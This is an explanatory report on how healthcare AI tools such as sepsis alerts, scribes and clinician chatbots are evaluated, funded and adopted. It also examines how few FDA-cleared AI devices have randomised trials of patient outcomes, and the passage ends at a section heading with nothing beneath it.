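# Investment in healthcare AI and the standard of trial evidence

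## What counts as evidence that a healthcare AI tool works?

Healthcare AI is software that uses machine learning or language models in patient care or to run health services. Some tools analyse scans, some predict which patients on a ward will deteriorate, and others write up consultations or prepare bills. Private investors put billions of dollars a year into the companies that make these tools, and hospitals, doctors and patients have adopted them quickly. Few of the tools have been tested in a randomised trial, which assigns patients, clinicians or sites by chance to use a tool or go without it, so that a later difference between the groups points to the tool as the cause. How much this matters depends on what a trial would show that cheaper studies do not.

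### Kinds of product

Image readers check X-rays, scans, retinal photographs or live colonoscopy video for signs of disease. Risk predictors use the electronic health record to estimate the likelihood of an event such as cardiac arrest, and alert staff when the estimate crosses a threshold. Decision support for clinicians proposes diagnoses or treatments, increasingly using a language model. Ambient scribes draft the clinical note from the audio of a consultation. Patients use chatbots and phone apps for things like mental health support or checking a patch of skin. Administrative software schedules operating theatres, codes bills and writes requests for prior authorisation (an insurer's consent before treatment).

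Categories of healthcare AI tools can overlap. In *AI, Health, and Health Care Today and Tomorrow*, the report of a summit convened by the medical journal JAMA, Angus, Khera and colleagues (2025) class AI scribes as hybrids because one tool may produce a note, a bill and a suggested diagnosis from the same conversation. They also found that tools are evaluated less the further they are from the clinician's decision. There are many published studies of clinical tools, but studies of consumer apps cover a tiny fraction of the market, studies of scribes mostly measure satisfaction and workflow, and studies of purely administrative software barely exist. Yet a scheduling tool can change who gets urgent surgery in time, and a hospital may never trace the change to the software because no rule requires anyone to check. Permission to sell a tool is also weak evidence that it works, because many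 clinical tools reach the US market through 510(k) clearance, which is based on similarity to a device already on sale and usually involves no new clinical trial.

### From old records to daily use

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, and early treatment can save lives. In a hypothetical example, a company builds a model that recalculates every inpatient's risk of sepsis throughout the day and alerts the nurse when the risk is high.

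The company starts with retrospective validation, which means running the model on past patients' records and comparing its scores with what happened to them. This costs little and doesn't affect anyone's care. The usual summary figure is the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis above a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect model gets 1. A high AUC can still mislead. Past records include antibiotic orders and lactate tests that doctors ordered because they already suspected sepsis, and a model that learns from those orders is partly predicting the doctors' suspicions. The definition of the disease can also change. International guidelines redefined sepsis around organ dysfunction in 2016, and *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* (Fosset, Pensier and colleagues, 2026)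 reports that models trained on the older criteria performed erratically against the new ones. The paper also describes models for antipsychotic treatment whose accuracy fell almost to chance when researchers moved them from one hospital to another.

Next, a hospital runs the model on live data but hides the output from staff, which researchers call a silent trial or shadow mode. In the English evaluation behind *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, for example, radiologists and clinicians could not see what the software had flagged, so it had no influence on care. A silent trial exposes faults that testing on archived data misses, such as a blood result that carries the time of the sample in the old records but reaches the live system two hours later. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence*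 (Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) found 75 such studies from 2015 to 2025. Most reported AUC and similar technical measures, but far fewer checked the output against what clinicians at the site established to be true. No formal guidelines for silent trials exist, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026), although an international group, Project CANAIRI, is working on some. A silent trial cannot show what nurses and doctors will do once they see the alert.

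The hospital then switches on the alerts and follows patients in a prospective study. This tests the tool together with the screen, the staff training and the ward, any of which can cause it to fail. Fosset and colleagues cite a system for reading retinal photographs that matched specialists in a large retrospective study but failed in clinics in Thailand, where poor lighting and slow internet connections caused it to reject images or time out. Even if the sepsis alert works on the ward and deaths fall after its launch, the hospital cannot be sure that the alert was the cause. The winter may have been mild, or a new intensive care team may have arrived. The alert may also prompt doctors to diagnose milder cases, which lowers the death rate per case of sepsis without saving anyone.

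A randomised trial accounts for those explanations, because they affect both groups alike. Many accurate models show no clear benefit in such trials. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Clinical impact and quality of randomized controlled trials*, reviewed 65 trials of prediction tools, over half of which were traditional statistical models. Where developers had reported an AUC on outside data, the median was a respectable 0.83. Yet in 25 of the 65 trials, the tool did not significantly improve the main outcome.

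Trials have their own weaknesses. A result from one teaching hospital may not hold in a rural one, and a small trial can miss a real effect. Fosset and colleagues add that a conventional trial takes a year or more, by which time the developer may have replaced the model. This is a good reason to avoid slow trials with a fixed design, but not to give up randomisation, which Fosset and colleagues keep in their proposed alternative, the adaptive platform trial. New versions of a model enter such a trial as new arms, and old ones drop out. They would still put novel or high-risk tools through trials before deployment, but would let low-risk tools with solid external validation skip that stage. Randomisation can also be quick. Angus and colleagues note that many other industries, including insurance, routinely run rapid randomised comparisons of their software, which hospitals rarely do.

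Monitoring follows adoption because models drift, meaning that their performance decays as patients, coding habits and treatments change. A successful alert can also distort the data used to retrain it. Staff treat the flagged patients early, the patients survive, and a model retrained on those records learns that the warning signs are harmless. Monitoring can catch such decay, but it cannot show that the alert saves lives, because once every ward has it there is no comparison group. Fosset and colleagues add that accuracy and benefit can change independently after launch. Staff may stop responding to an alert that is as accurate as ever, or they may sensibly override one that has got worse. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 review, found little direct evidence of how organisations monitor, adapt and retire models in practice.

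### Why accuracy is not benefit

A hypothetical model screens 10,000 hospital patients, of whom 2% develop sepsis. It flags 80% of the patients who develop sepsis (its sensitivity) and raises no alert for 90% of those who don't (its specificity).

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alert | 160 | 980 | 1,140 |
| No alert | 40 | 8,820 | 8,860 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

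Of the 1,140 alerts, 160 are correct, or about 14%. The model classifies 89.8% of patients correctly, but a model that never raised an alert would classify 98% correctly. The share of correct alerts also depends on where the hospital installs the tool. On a ward where 10% of patients develop sepsis, the same sensitivity and specificity give 800 true alerts and 900 false ones, so 47% of alerts are correct.

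These figures are realistic. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that a widely available model had an AUC of 0.86 and that 14.5% of its alerts were correct when the researchers counted per hospital stay. When they counted every prediction separately, about 4% were correct, or 24 false alerts for each true one.

None of the 160 true alerts helps anyone unless staff act sooner than they would have done anyway. The expected benefit is a product:

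patients helped = true alerts × share that arrive before staff have noticed × share that staff act on × chance that acting sooner changes the outcome

*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, a study in two county emergency departments, found that half of the alerts for patients with sepsis came after it had set in, so suppose half arrive in time. Suppose staff act on 30% of those, the top of the 22–30% range for passive alerts in *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare*, a review of 54 randomised trials. Suppose also, for illustration, that earlier treatment saves one in ten of the patients it reaches. The tool would then save 160 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 2.4 lives per 10,000 patients. It would also produce 980 false alerts, which would take up about 82 hours of staff time at five minutes each and could also lead to unnecessary antibiotics.

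Saving 2.4 lives would be worthwhile, but a model with the same AUC could just as easily save none, because only the first term of the product depends on the model's accuracy and the other terms depend on the ward.

### Three types of outcome

The value of a trial's result depends on which outcome the trial measures. Patient outcomes, such as survival, serious illness, function and quality of life, matter to patients in themselves. A surrogate outcome is a substitute for a patient outcome, such as the number of polyps found in a colonoscopy in place of the number of cancers prevented. A process outcome describes how care is delivered, such as the minutes from alert to antibiotic or the hours a doctor spends on notes.

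Researchers have a practical reason to prefer surrogate and process outcomes, because trials that use them can be smaller. If one in five patients with sepsis dies, the hypothetical alert would cut deaths from 40 to 37.6 per 10,000 admissions. To detect that difference with the usual 80% power and 5% significance level, a trial would need roughly a million admissions in each arm. It could detect a change in time to antibiotics with far fewer admissions. However, a faster or tidier process does not necessarily benefit patients.

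Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, tested a language model that gave clinicians advice as they typed their notes in 16 primary care clinics in Kenya. Experts who reviewed 2,000 of the consultations rated the care plans better with the tool, and the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 1.71 times as high. Treatment failure within 14 days, the main outcome, occurred in 2.2% of patients with the tool and 2.0% without it. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds ratio was 0.77 in the tool's favour (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), so the data are compatible with a useful reduction or none at all. The investigators estimated that detecting modest differences in hospital admissions and deaths would require more than 100,000 patients. The trial provides good evidence that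 the tool improved treatment plans, but whether patients recover better as a result remains open.

For some tools, a process outcome is the right one to measure. If a hospital buys an AI scribe to save doctors' time, a trial should measure that time and check that the notes have not become less safe.

### Whom to randomise

Drug trials usually randomise individual patients. This often fails with software, because a doctor who uses the tool for some patients carries habits over to the others. Trialists call this contamination, and it shrinks the apparent difference between the groups. Agweyu and colleagues therefore randomised 103 clinicians and counted each patient under the clinician who saw them. Even so, a configuration error briefly gave some clinicians in the control group access to the tool. Other trials have to randomise larger units. The British trial in *Improving Musculoskeletal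 Care Quality With a Web-Based Clinical Decision Support System* randomised 19 general practices, because once the system was installed in a practice, every clinician there could open it. Having each clinician work for a while with the tool and then without it doesn't solve the problem, because they retain what they learned in the first period.

A cluster trial randomises groups instead of individual patients, which reduces its statistical power. Patients of the same clinician tend to have similar outcomes, so each additional one adds less information than an unrelated patient would. The standard correction divides the number of patients by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of patients per cluster and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of patients in the same cluster. The Kenyan trial enrolled about 94 patients per clinician. If ρ were 0.02, its 9,691 patients would provide as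 much information as about 3,400 individually randomised ones.

A stepped-wedge trial is a cluster trial in which every site eventually gets the tool, in random order. Hospitals like the design because none of them misses out, and it suits rollouts that have to happen in stages anyway. *AI-Assisted Chest X-Ray Interpretation in Resource-Limited Settings* sets out a trial in which the clusters are Brazilian cities, and doctors in each city begin by reading chest X-rays unaided. *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* describes a planned 12-month trial with five phases. Hospitals switch to the tool at four points, with a seven-day gap at each switch to limit overlap between patients treated before and after. The design's weakness is that more sites have the tool late in the study than early, so anything else that improves over the same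 period looks like an effect of the tool unless the analysis adjusts for time correctly.

Most trials test whether the tool is better than usual care. A non-inferiority trial tests whether it is no worse by more than a margin fixed in advance, which makes sense when the expected gain is time or money. Suppose a clinic wants software to replace a specialist's first look at retinal photographs. It might accept at most two extra missed cases per 1,000 patients, and the trial would succeed only if the confidence interval ruled out anything worse. Finding no significant difference does not show this, since the trial may have been too small to detect one. Agweyu and colleagues note that they set no such margin beforehand for their own safety data, so the absence of a visible difference does not establish that the tool is as safe as usual care. Of the 65 trials that Zhou and colleagues reviewed,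 only two tested non-inferiority. Group designs were also uncommon, with seven ordinary cluster trials and seven stepped-wedge trials.

### Reporting rules

Readers can judge a trial only if they know what it tested. Two sets of rules from 2020, SPIRIT-AI for trial protocols and CONSORT-AI for finished reports, add 15 and 14 items to the general checklists for trials. These items include the version of the algorithm and how its inputs are handled (Ibrahim, Liu and colleagues, *Reporting guidelines for clinical trials of artificial intelligence interventions*, 2021). The general checklists were updated in the *SPIRIT 2025 Statement* and the *CONSORT 2025 statement*, but the AI additions still date from 2020, and no version for trials of generative AI has replaced them. In *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI*, Ko, Hwang and colleagues (2026) checked 74 reports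 of such trials. Nine cited CONSORT-AI, and 17 fully reported which version of the model the participants had used.

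## How much money is going into healthcare AI, and how widely are the tools used?

No single data series covers all the money going into healthcare AI. One of the longest-running comes from Rock Health, a venture fund and advisory firm that has tracked US digital health startups since 2011 and owns stakes in some of the companies it counts. Its totals include a good deal of money that has little to do with AI, because digital health covers online clinics, fitness rings and job boards for clinicians as well as software that reads scans.

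### Boom or recovery?

The table gives Rock Health's figures for US startups. A mega deal is a funding round of $100 million or more.

| Period | Total raised | Deals | Share raised in mega deals | Share raised by AI companies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2021 | $29.1 billion | 729 | 57% | |
| 2022 | $15.3 billion | 572 | | |
| 2023 | $10.9 billion | | | |
| 2024 | $10.5 billion | 509 | 22% | 37% |
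| 2025 | $14.2 billion | 482 | 42% | 54% |
| January to June 2026 | $7.4 billion | 244 | 45% | discontinued |
| January to September 2026 | $11.1 billion | 358 | | discontinued |

The totals alone look more like a recovery than a boom. Digital health funding rose 35% in 2025, according to Rock Health's *2025 year-end digital health funding overview*, and was about 36% above its 2019 level after inflation. But it was less than half of the 2021 record reported in Rock Health's *2021 year-end digital health funding*, and venture investment across all US industries nearly doubled that year. Rock Health's total for 2022 was just over half of the 2021 figure (HIT Consultant, 2023), and funding kept falling until 2024.

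Growth has since slowed again. Rock Health's *H1 2026 funding and market overview* (2026) reports that funding in the first half of the year was $1 billion higher than in the same months of 2025. Startups had raised $11.1 billion by the end of September, according to Pennic's *Rock Health Q3 2026 Market Update* (2026). At that pace, the total for the year would be near $14.8 billion, about 4% more than in 2025 before adjusting for inflation.

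AI companies took 37% of digital health funding in 2024 and 54% in 2025. Their funding nearly doubled, from about $3.9 billion to $7.7 billion, while funding for all other companies in the sector stayed at roughly $6.5 billion. AI companies therefore account for the entire increase in digital health funding.

Some of the doubling may come from companies relabelling themselves as AI businesses. Rock Health called a company "AI-enabled" if AI was a core part of its product, and it relied at least partly on what companies made public. AI companies raised about 19% more per deal than others in 2025, and 61% more at Series C (typically the third major funding round), which gave startups a reason to emphasise AI in their pitches. Rock Health also counted the whole of a funding round as AI investment, even if the company spent much of it on sales staff or nurses.

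These data don't show whether the trend continued in 2026. Rock Health stopped applying the AI label early in the year because AI had become too common to distinguish companies. If the 2025 share still held, AI companies would have raised about $6 billion of the $11.1 billion. The share under the old definition is probably higher, but part of any rise would only reflect how common AI has become.

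### Who gets the money, and for what

A small number of companies raise much of the money. In the first half of 2026, 20 mega deals, 8% of all deals, brought in 45% of funding. Their share of funding was 22% in 2024, although it was higher in 2021 than in 2026. The average deal in 2025 was $29.3 million and the median was $12 million. Rock Health calculates that funding in 2025 would have been lower than in 2024 without the year's nine best-funded companies. That comparison is a little unfair because it still counts the largest rounds of 2024, but it shows how few companies the growth depends on.

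Several of them sell AI to clinicians. Abridge makes an ambient scribe, OpenEvidence answers clinicians' questions from the medical literature, and Hippocratic AI makes agents that talk to patients. Each closed two mega deals within months of each other in 2025. Aidoc, whose software flags urgent findings on scans, raised $150 million twice in less than a year. Companies with that much cash could pay for large trials, though they won't necessarily do so, while a startup with the median round would struggle to pay for one.

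The largest share of the money goes to software for running care. Companies in clinical and non-clinical workflow, which covers work such as writing notes and billing, raised 42% of the $9.9 billion invested in the first three quarters of 2025, or about $4.2 billion, according to Rock Health's *Q3 digital health funding* (2025). Their share for the full year was 39%, but it would have been about 42% without one October deal, in which Oura, which makes a ring that tracks sleep and activity, raised $900 million.

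Angus and colleagues found that few studies of workflow tools measure patient outcomes. This may be reasonable for billing tools, since they aren't meant to improve survival. It is more concerning for AI scribes, because the next doctor will rely on their notes.

Among disease areas, mental health has attracted the most funding for seven years in a row, but much of that money is not for AI. For example, Talkiatry, one of the largest recipients in early 2026, raised $210 million and employs psychiatrists who see patients by video.

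### What the totals leave out

Rock Health counts only venture rounds of $2 million or more in US companies, according to G2 Intelligence's *Huge Digital Health Fundraising Growth May Not Continue in 2022*. The data firm CB Insights uses a broader definition that covers deals worldwide and includes companies that use AI to discover drugs. Its total for the second quarter of 2026 was $5.7 billion (Pennic, 2026, *CB Insights Q2 2026 State of Digital Health Report*), compared with Rock Health's $3.2 billion. Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company in London, raised $2.1 billion of the CB Insights total (37%) in a single round, and Chai Discovery, another drug-discovery company, raised $400 million. Without those two rounds, CB Insights' worldwide total would be $3.2 billion.

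The two firms also disagree about the trend. CB Insights counted 228 deals that quarter, its lowest number in over a decade, while Rock Health's count for the first half of the year was almost the same as in 2025. Any quoted figure for "digital health investment" therefore needs a source. Rock Health includes some software that supports drug and medical device research, its largest category in 2021 at $5.8 billion. But it evidently excludes Isomorphic's round, since its mid-2026 overview still lists Oura's $900 million as the largest digital health deal ever.

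Venture totals also exclude what established companies spend from their own budgets, and nobody outside those companies knows how much that is. Microsoft sells DAX Copilot, one of the three most widely adopted scribes in US hospitals. GE Healthcare and Siemens Healthineers hold more US authorisations for AI devices than any startup, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. EMARKETER's *Openevidence Trends & Statistics* notes that OpenAI offered physicians a free version of ChatGPT in April 2026.

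These figures also exclude acquisitions. In the first half of 2026, Thoreau Group, a holding company, signed a $12 billion agreement to take control of Ensemble Health, which manages hospital billing. That is more than US digital health startups raised in total from January to September.

Venture funding figures also leave out what hospitals and clinics pay for the products. They reflect what investors expect customers to spend in future, which can differ greatly from what customers spend now. Funding is a poor guide to how widely a product is used, because a company may raise hundreds of millions of dollars before many hospitals have bought anything, and a free product can reach most doctors in the country without anyone buying it.

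### Scribes in hospitals

In healthcare AI, "adoption" can mean that a hospital has signed a contract or that a doctor has opened an account, and neither shows that anyone uses the tool every day.

The most careful count of scribe adoption is *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (2026), by researchers at Emory University. Epic, the largest US vendor of electronic health records, gave them data on which health systems had adopted a scribe through its marketplace for third-party apps. In June 2025, 1,744 of the 2,784 US hospitals on Epic's system (62.6%) had adopted one. This figure often needs correcting when people repeat it, because Epic's customers are only 42% of US hospitals and the researchers had no data on the rest. The known adopters make up 27% of all US hospitals.

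The count overstates use in one way and understates it in another. It included any hospital whose parent health system had installed a scribe or was still installing one, even if only a few of the system's clinics had access. It left out any scribe that hospitals obtained by another route. That omission matters more now that Epic has its own scribe built into its record system, which *Transforming Cardiology with AI* (Meijer and de Jong, 2026) describes. Meijer and de Jong's hospital in Amsterdam was the first in mainland Europe to adopt Epic's scribe. The true figure for late 2026 is very likely higher than 62.6%, but there is no equally careful count for that period.

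Hospitals with stronger finances and busier staff were more likely to adopt AI scribes. After adjustment for other characteristics, adoption was 58% among hospitals with the weakest operating margins and 68% among those with the strongest. It rose from 62% at hospitals with the lowest workload per member of staff to 73% at those with the highest. Adoption differed most by ownership: about 70% of non-profit hospitals had a scribe, compared with 45% of government hospitals and 29% of for-profit ones. Cost alone does not easily explain the low for-profit figure. The researchers suggest that for-profit hospitals may be less willing to accept upfront costs when the financial return is uncertain.

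Stanford HAI also ranks scribes as the most widely adopted type of clinical AI in 2025, and reports that Abridge grew from about 100 health systems to more than 150. The Abridge figures are customer counts, probably from the company itself, and don't measure how many doctors use the tool.

The available figures for individual doctors are more modest. RheumNow, a rheumatology news site, reports on a study of more than 1,800 clinicians with access to a scribe, only 32% of whom used it in more than half of their visits. *Beyond human ears* cites a large health system in which over 7,000 physicians used scribes in more than 2.5 million encounters over 14 months. That is about 26 encounters per physician per month, or little more than one per working day. Some of those physicians will have started late in the period, so regular users must have recorded many more. Even so, a hospital that has adopted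 a scribe may still write most of its notes without it.

### Clinicians who ask a chatbot

OpenEvidence has spread faster than scribes, and hospitals don't have to buy it. Doctors sign up with the identification number the federal government issues to licensed providers. The service is free and carries advertisements from drug and device companies.

Most of the figures come from the company, which raises money at high valuations and so has an interest in reporting large user numbers. Stanford HAI repeats its claim that 40% of US physicians had adopted the service. By May 2026 the company was telling NBC News that about 650,000 US physicians, roughly two-thirds of the total, used the service and that they had consulted it during nearly 27 million patient encounters in April alone. Boing Boing's *Two-thirds of US doctors now ask an AI chatbot for treatment advice* (2026), which relays these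 figures, adds that the company's valuation had risen from $1 billion to $12 billion in a year. By October it was $15 billion, according to Stenlund's *AI-tjänst för läkare exploderar i USA* (2026).

A better source is an analysis of the platform's own logs by Patel, Finlayson, Jena and colleagues, published in the journal JAMA on 15 October 2026. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* (2026) reports that monthly active users rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026. Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026) records that 952,008 clinicians, including 556,200 physicians, sent about 271 million questions over the whole period. The other clinicians included nurse practitioners and physician assistants.

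The study isn't fully independent. Researchers at Harvard and Brigham and Women's Hospital led it with federal funding, but three of its authors work for OpenEvidence, and the JAMA Network licenses its articles to the platform, as the Swiss article *OpenEvidence* (2026) points out. Still, the study found that only 556,200 physicians had used the service at any time in two and a half years, nearly 100,000 fewer than the company had described as current users in May. Stricter checks on who counted as a physician might explain the gap. With about a million physicians in the country, the study's figure means that a little over half have tried OpenEvidence, not two-thirds. That is still rapid growth for a product that had 355 users at the start of 2024.

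About 90% of its users return from one month to the next. Jena contrasts this with electronic health records, which American doctors adopted slowly until the government intervened.

Just over half of the clinicians' questions in the logs concerned clinical decisions. A third of physicians' questions were about treatment and management, and 13.9% were about diagnosis. The share of questions outside the clinician's own specialty ranged from 35% in the lowest specialty to 88% in emergency medicine. It is sensible for doctors to use a reference tool to look up what they don't know, but it also means that they often ask about subjects where they are least able to spot a wrong answer. Relative to their numbers, doctors within ten years of graduation used the tool most. The study measured only use, so it cannot show whether the answers were right or whether patients did better.

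On 3 December 2026, OpenEvidence announced that any US hospital or health system could connect the service to its electronic health records for free (Hughes, 2026, *OpenEvidence rolls out free EHR integration for US hospitals*). Until then, most doctors could adopt it without asking anyone. Connecting it to the record system requires the hospital's agreement, so hospitals have a chance to ask for evidence, although they have one less of the usual reasons to ask because the connection is free.

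### What surveys find

Unlike one product's usage logs, a survey can cover every tool doctors use. In a March 2026 American Medical Association survey of 1,700 doctors, 72% were using generative AI for at least one purpose, but only 35% used it for direct patient care, meaning decisions about patients as opposed to administration. In *The Paradox of Medical AI Implementation*, the cardiologist Eric Topol cites both figures and scales them up to the roughly one million US physicians, which would mean about 350,000 use generative AI in decisions about care.

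That survey result is hard to reconcile with the 556,200 physicians in OpenEvidence's logs. The logs include anyone who ever asked a question, which explains part of the difference. The survey's wording probably matters too, because a doctor who checks the dose of an unfamiliar drug may think of that as looking something up rather than using AI to care for a patient. The survey is better for estimating how many doctors believe they rely on AI for decisions, and the logs for seeing what they actually type.

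Figures for the public are much less reliable. Topol reports that 12% of American adults use a chatbot every day, and that estimates of how many used one for health information in the past year range from 32% to 73%. Such a wide range suggests that the surveys asked different questions of different people. Many people also read AI-written health advice without choosing to. Stanford HAI reports that Google places an AI summary at the top of 84% to 92% of health-related searches, depending on the type of query. Only some respondents will count reading these summaries as using AI for health. These figures suggest that at least about a third of adults have used a chatbot for health questions, and that many more have read an AI's answer to one.

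Investment and use differ more in mental health than in any other area of healthcare AI. Investors fund chatbots designed for mental health, with clinician oversight and outside safety checks. But far more people take mental health problems to general-purpose chatbots, as Rock Health acknowledges, and the companies that make those chatbots raised their money for other reasons.

### Topol's paradox

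In an essay in his newsletter *Ground Truths* in early May 2026, Topol compares these adoption figures with the evidence and argues that the better-tested tools are used less. AI for medical images has a decade of research behind it. Topol counts 44 randomised trials of software that helps doctors find polyps during colonoscopy, and cites a trial of AI in breast screening with more than 100,000 women. Neither tool has become a standard part of American practice. A large share of the medical profession already uses language models, which have had only a handful of trials in real clinics, including the Kenyan one by Agweyu and colleagues. Most other studies of language models used written cases, simulations or actors in place of patients.

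The contrast is real, but the evidence for imaging tools is uneven. AI for colonoscopy and mammography has been tested in randomised trials. Topol's list of missed opportunities also includes software that estimates the risk of heart disease, Parkinson's and other conditions from a photograph of the retina, and software that detects pancreatic cancer on CT scans up to three years before radiologists do. He supports these with accuracy figures. The pancreatic tool, for example, found 73% of hidden cancers, compared with 39% for radiologists. That is impressive, but a hospital could reasonably wait for a trial before using it to screen every scan. Even the colonoscopy trials mostly show that doctors find more polyps, which is a surrogate outcome. Topol also gives no adoption rate for any imaging tool, so "slow" is his judgement. The number of authorised devices doesn't measure adoption either,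 because, as Stanford HAI warns, financial and institutional barriers can keep authorised devices from being used.

The part about language models is better supported. Topol accepts that much of the use is an extension of web search, and that AI gives strong support with summaries and paperwork. He wants proof of better outcomes only where a model helps to make a diagnosis or choose a treatment. In the JAMA study, published five months after his essay, treatment, management and diagnosis together made up about 47% of physicians' questions to OpenEvidence, the most closely studied platform. Nearly half of the activity there therefore falls into the category where he finds the evidence missing.

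Topol blames the slower spread of the better-tested tools, at least for retinal images, on a lack of payment and of anyone to organise the rollout. The adoption figures suggest a broader explanation. A hospital usually has to justify the cost of an imaging tool before installing it, then fit it into the radiologists' or endoscopists' routine, and much of the benefit goes to patients years later. By contrast, a doctor can start using OpenEvidence in minutes for free. Scribes spread quickly too, even though hospitals have to pay for them. They promise to save doctors' time, which the hospital notices within weeks, and the busiest hospitals adopted them most. This suggests that adoption depends mainly on who has to agree and how soon they gain from it, which a trial showing a benefit to patients doesn't change.

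## How many healthcare AI products have been tested in trials?

Published counts of trials in healthcare AI range from three to 8,532. The lower figure is the number of AI devices authorised by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for which researchers found a trial designed to measure patient outcomes. The higher figure counts AI studies of any kind on a public register, including thousands that only analyse old records. Neither is a good measure of how many products have been tested in trials, but the lower one is closer.

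### Authorised devices

The figure of three comes from Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*. They started with the FDA's public list of AI devices as of 5 December 2025 and a catalogue from the American College of Radiology, then looked for evidence in three steps. First, they ran an automated search of PubMed, the main index of medical papers, combining the names of devices and manufacturers with words such as "mortality" and "readmission". Next, they used a program to extract any registration numbers from ClinicalTrials.gov, the US government's register of trials, that appeared in the summaries the FDA publishes when it clears a device. Finally, they searched PubMed for papers that quoted those numbers.

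Of the 1,357 devices, 34 (2.5%) had a registered trial. Twelve had results on the register, 12 had a peer-reviewed paper and three had a trial of patient outcomes. Twenty-five of the 34 trials enrolled 500 people or fewer. About 62% were observational, so at most 13 could have been randomised. The main outcome was diagnostic accuracy or another surrogate in 28 trials and a process outcome in three.

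Three trials had a patient outcome as their main outcome. Abulibdeh and colleagues present them as the last stage of a funnel, after publication, but the number matches a table that sorts all 34 registered trials, published or not, by main outcome. Investigators can register a trial of survival and never report it, so fewer than three devices may have published results. But the count also leaves out any trial that recorded deaths as a secondary outcome.

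The percentage of devices with a registered trial differs widely between specialties. Radiology accounts for 1,059 of the devices but only three of the trials. In all other specialties together, 31 of 298 devices (about 10%) had a registered trial.

The rate is low in radiology partly because the FDA's list includes many products that nobody would test for an effect on survival. *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* reports that a substantial share of authorisations now covers AI built into imaging equipment, mostly from a few large manufacturers. Software that sharpens a scan or measures an organ's volume needs to be accurate, but its effect on how long patients live would be nearly impossible to detect.

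The list also counts some products more than once, because an updated version can need a new authorisation. A 2025 analysis by Singh and colleagues found that 1,016 authorisations covered 736 distinct devices, according to Carey's *New taxonomy clarifies function and data inputs of AI medical devices*. If the same ratio holds for the longer list, its 1,357 entries represent about 980 products, and the share with a registered trial rises from 2.5% to about 3.5%.

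### The 2.4% figure

Another common claim is that only 2.4% of AI devices with clinical studies are supported by randomised trials. Stanford HAI credits this figure to Singh and colleagues' analysis of the 1,016 authorisations. But Carey describes that analysis as classifying devices by function and type of data, and mentions no count of trial designs. The figure probably comes from an earlier study by Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025), *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, which reports the same percentage.

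Windecker and colleagues read the FDA's public documents for all 903 AI devices listed by the end of August 2024. They recorded what kind of clinical study, if any, each company had reported when it applied.

| Evidence in the FDA documents | Devices |
| --- | --- |
| Randomised study | 12 |
| Prospective study, not randomised | 41 |
| Retrospective study | 193 |
| Clinical study of unstated design | 259 |
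| Statement that there was no clinical study | 218 |
| No information either way | 180 |

Twelve devices had a randomised study, which is 2.4% of the 505 devices with a clinical study and 1.3% of all 903 devices. Shortening this to "2.4% of AI devices" overstates the evidence. The 2.4% figure could also be too low, because the documents did not state the design of about half the studies. Among the 246 devices whose study design is known, the randomised share is 4.9%. But companies have good reason to mention a randomised trial, so the studies of unstated design probably include few.

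Windecker and colleagues found 53 devices with a prospective study, randomised or not. Abulibdeh and colleagues later found 34 registered trials on a list one and a half times as long. The later count therefore missed prospective studies of at least 19 devices, either because the company never registered the study or because the FDA summary didn't give the registration number.

### Is three too low?

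Both studies depend on documents that companies submit to get their products authorised. These describe the companies' own tests up to that point, so they would not be expected to include a trial run by a university that buys a product two years later.

This can miss trials such as MASAI, the large Swedish breast-screening trial that Topol cites. Researchers at Lund University led the trial, which tested Transpara, software from the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical. Stanford HAI lists a version of Transpara among the products cleared by the FDA, so a complete count of trials of authorised products should include MASAI.

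MASAI is almost certainly missing from the 34 trials. None is known to have taken place only in one country outside the United States, as MASAI did, though the location of one is unknown. Companies alone sponsored 32. MASAI could be in the count only if it were the trial of unknown location and also one of the two that companies did not sponsor alone. Abulibdeh and colleagues knew about MASAI, because they cite its 2023 safety analysis in their introduction, but their method was unlikely to find it. The FDA summaries wouldn't mention it, and the PubMed search used words such as "mortality" and "complications", which a paper on cancer detection might not contain.

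It is debatable whether MASAI would also raise the count from three to four. Its main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds. An interval cancer is a serious illness, but in a screening trial it mostly serves as a proxy for later deaths from breast cancer. The trial also tested an older version of the product, since it published its first results in 2023 and the version that Stanford HAI lists dates from 2024. Treating the newer version as untested seems too strict if the update was minor, but it would be reasonable if the company had replaced the underlying model.

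MASAI is unlikely to be the only omission. Hadida Barzilai, Sudri and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care*, searched medical journals instead of FDA documents and found 11 randomised trials of AI in heart care up to November 2024. Eight took place outside the United States, and companies funded only two. One of the 11, in Taiwan, followed 15,965 patients and measured deaths from any cause. The review doesn't record which products have FDA authorisation, so it can't give a corrected total, but it shows that searching journals finds a very different set of trials from searching FDA documents. Similarly, in colonoscopy, Topol's 44 randomised trials of polyp-detection software outnumber the trials that Abulibdeh and colleagues found for all types of device combined, although many of the 44 may have tested products that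 are not sold in the United States.

The figure of three is therefore unreliable, and probably too low. The broader conclusion, that few devices have had a trial of patient outcomes, is much more reliable. Even if the true number were ten times as high, it would be 30 out of about 980 products, or 3%.

### Everything on the register

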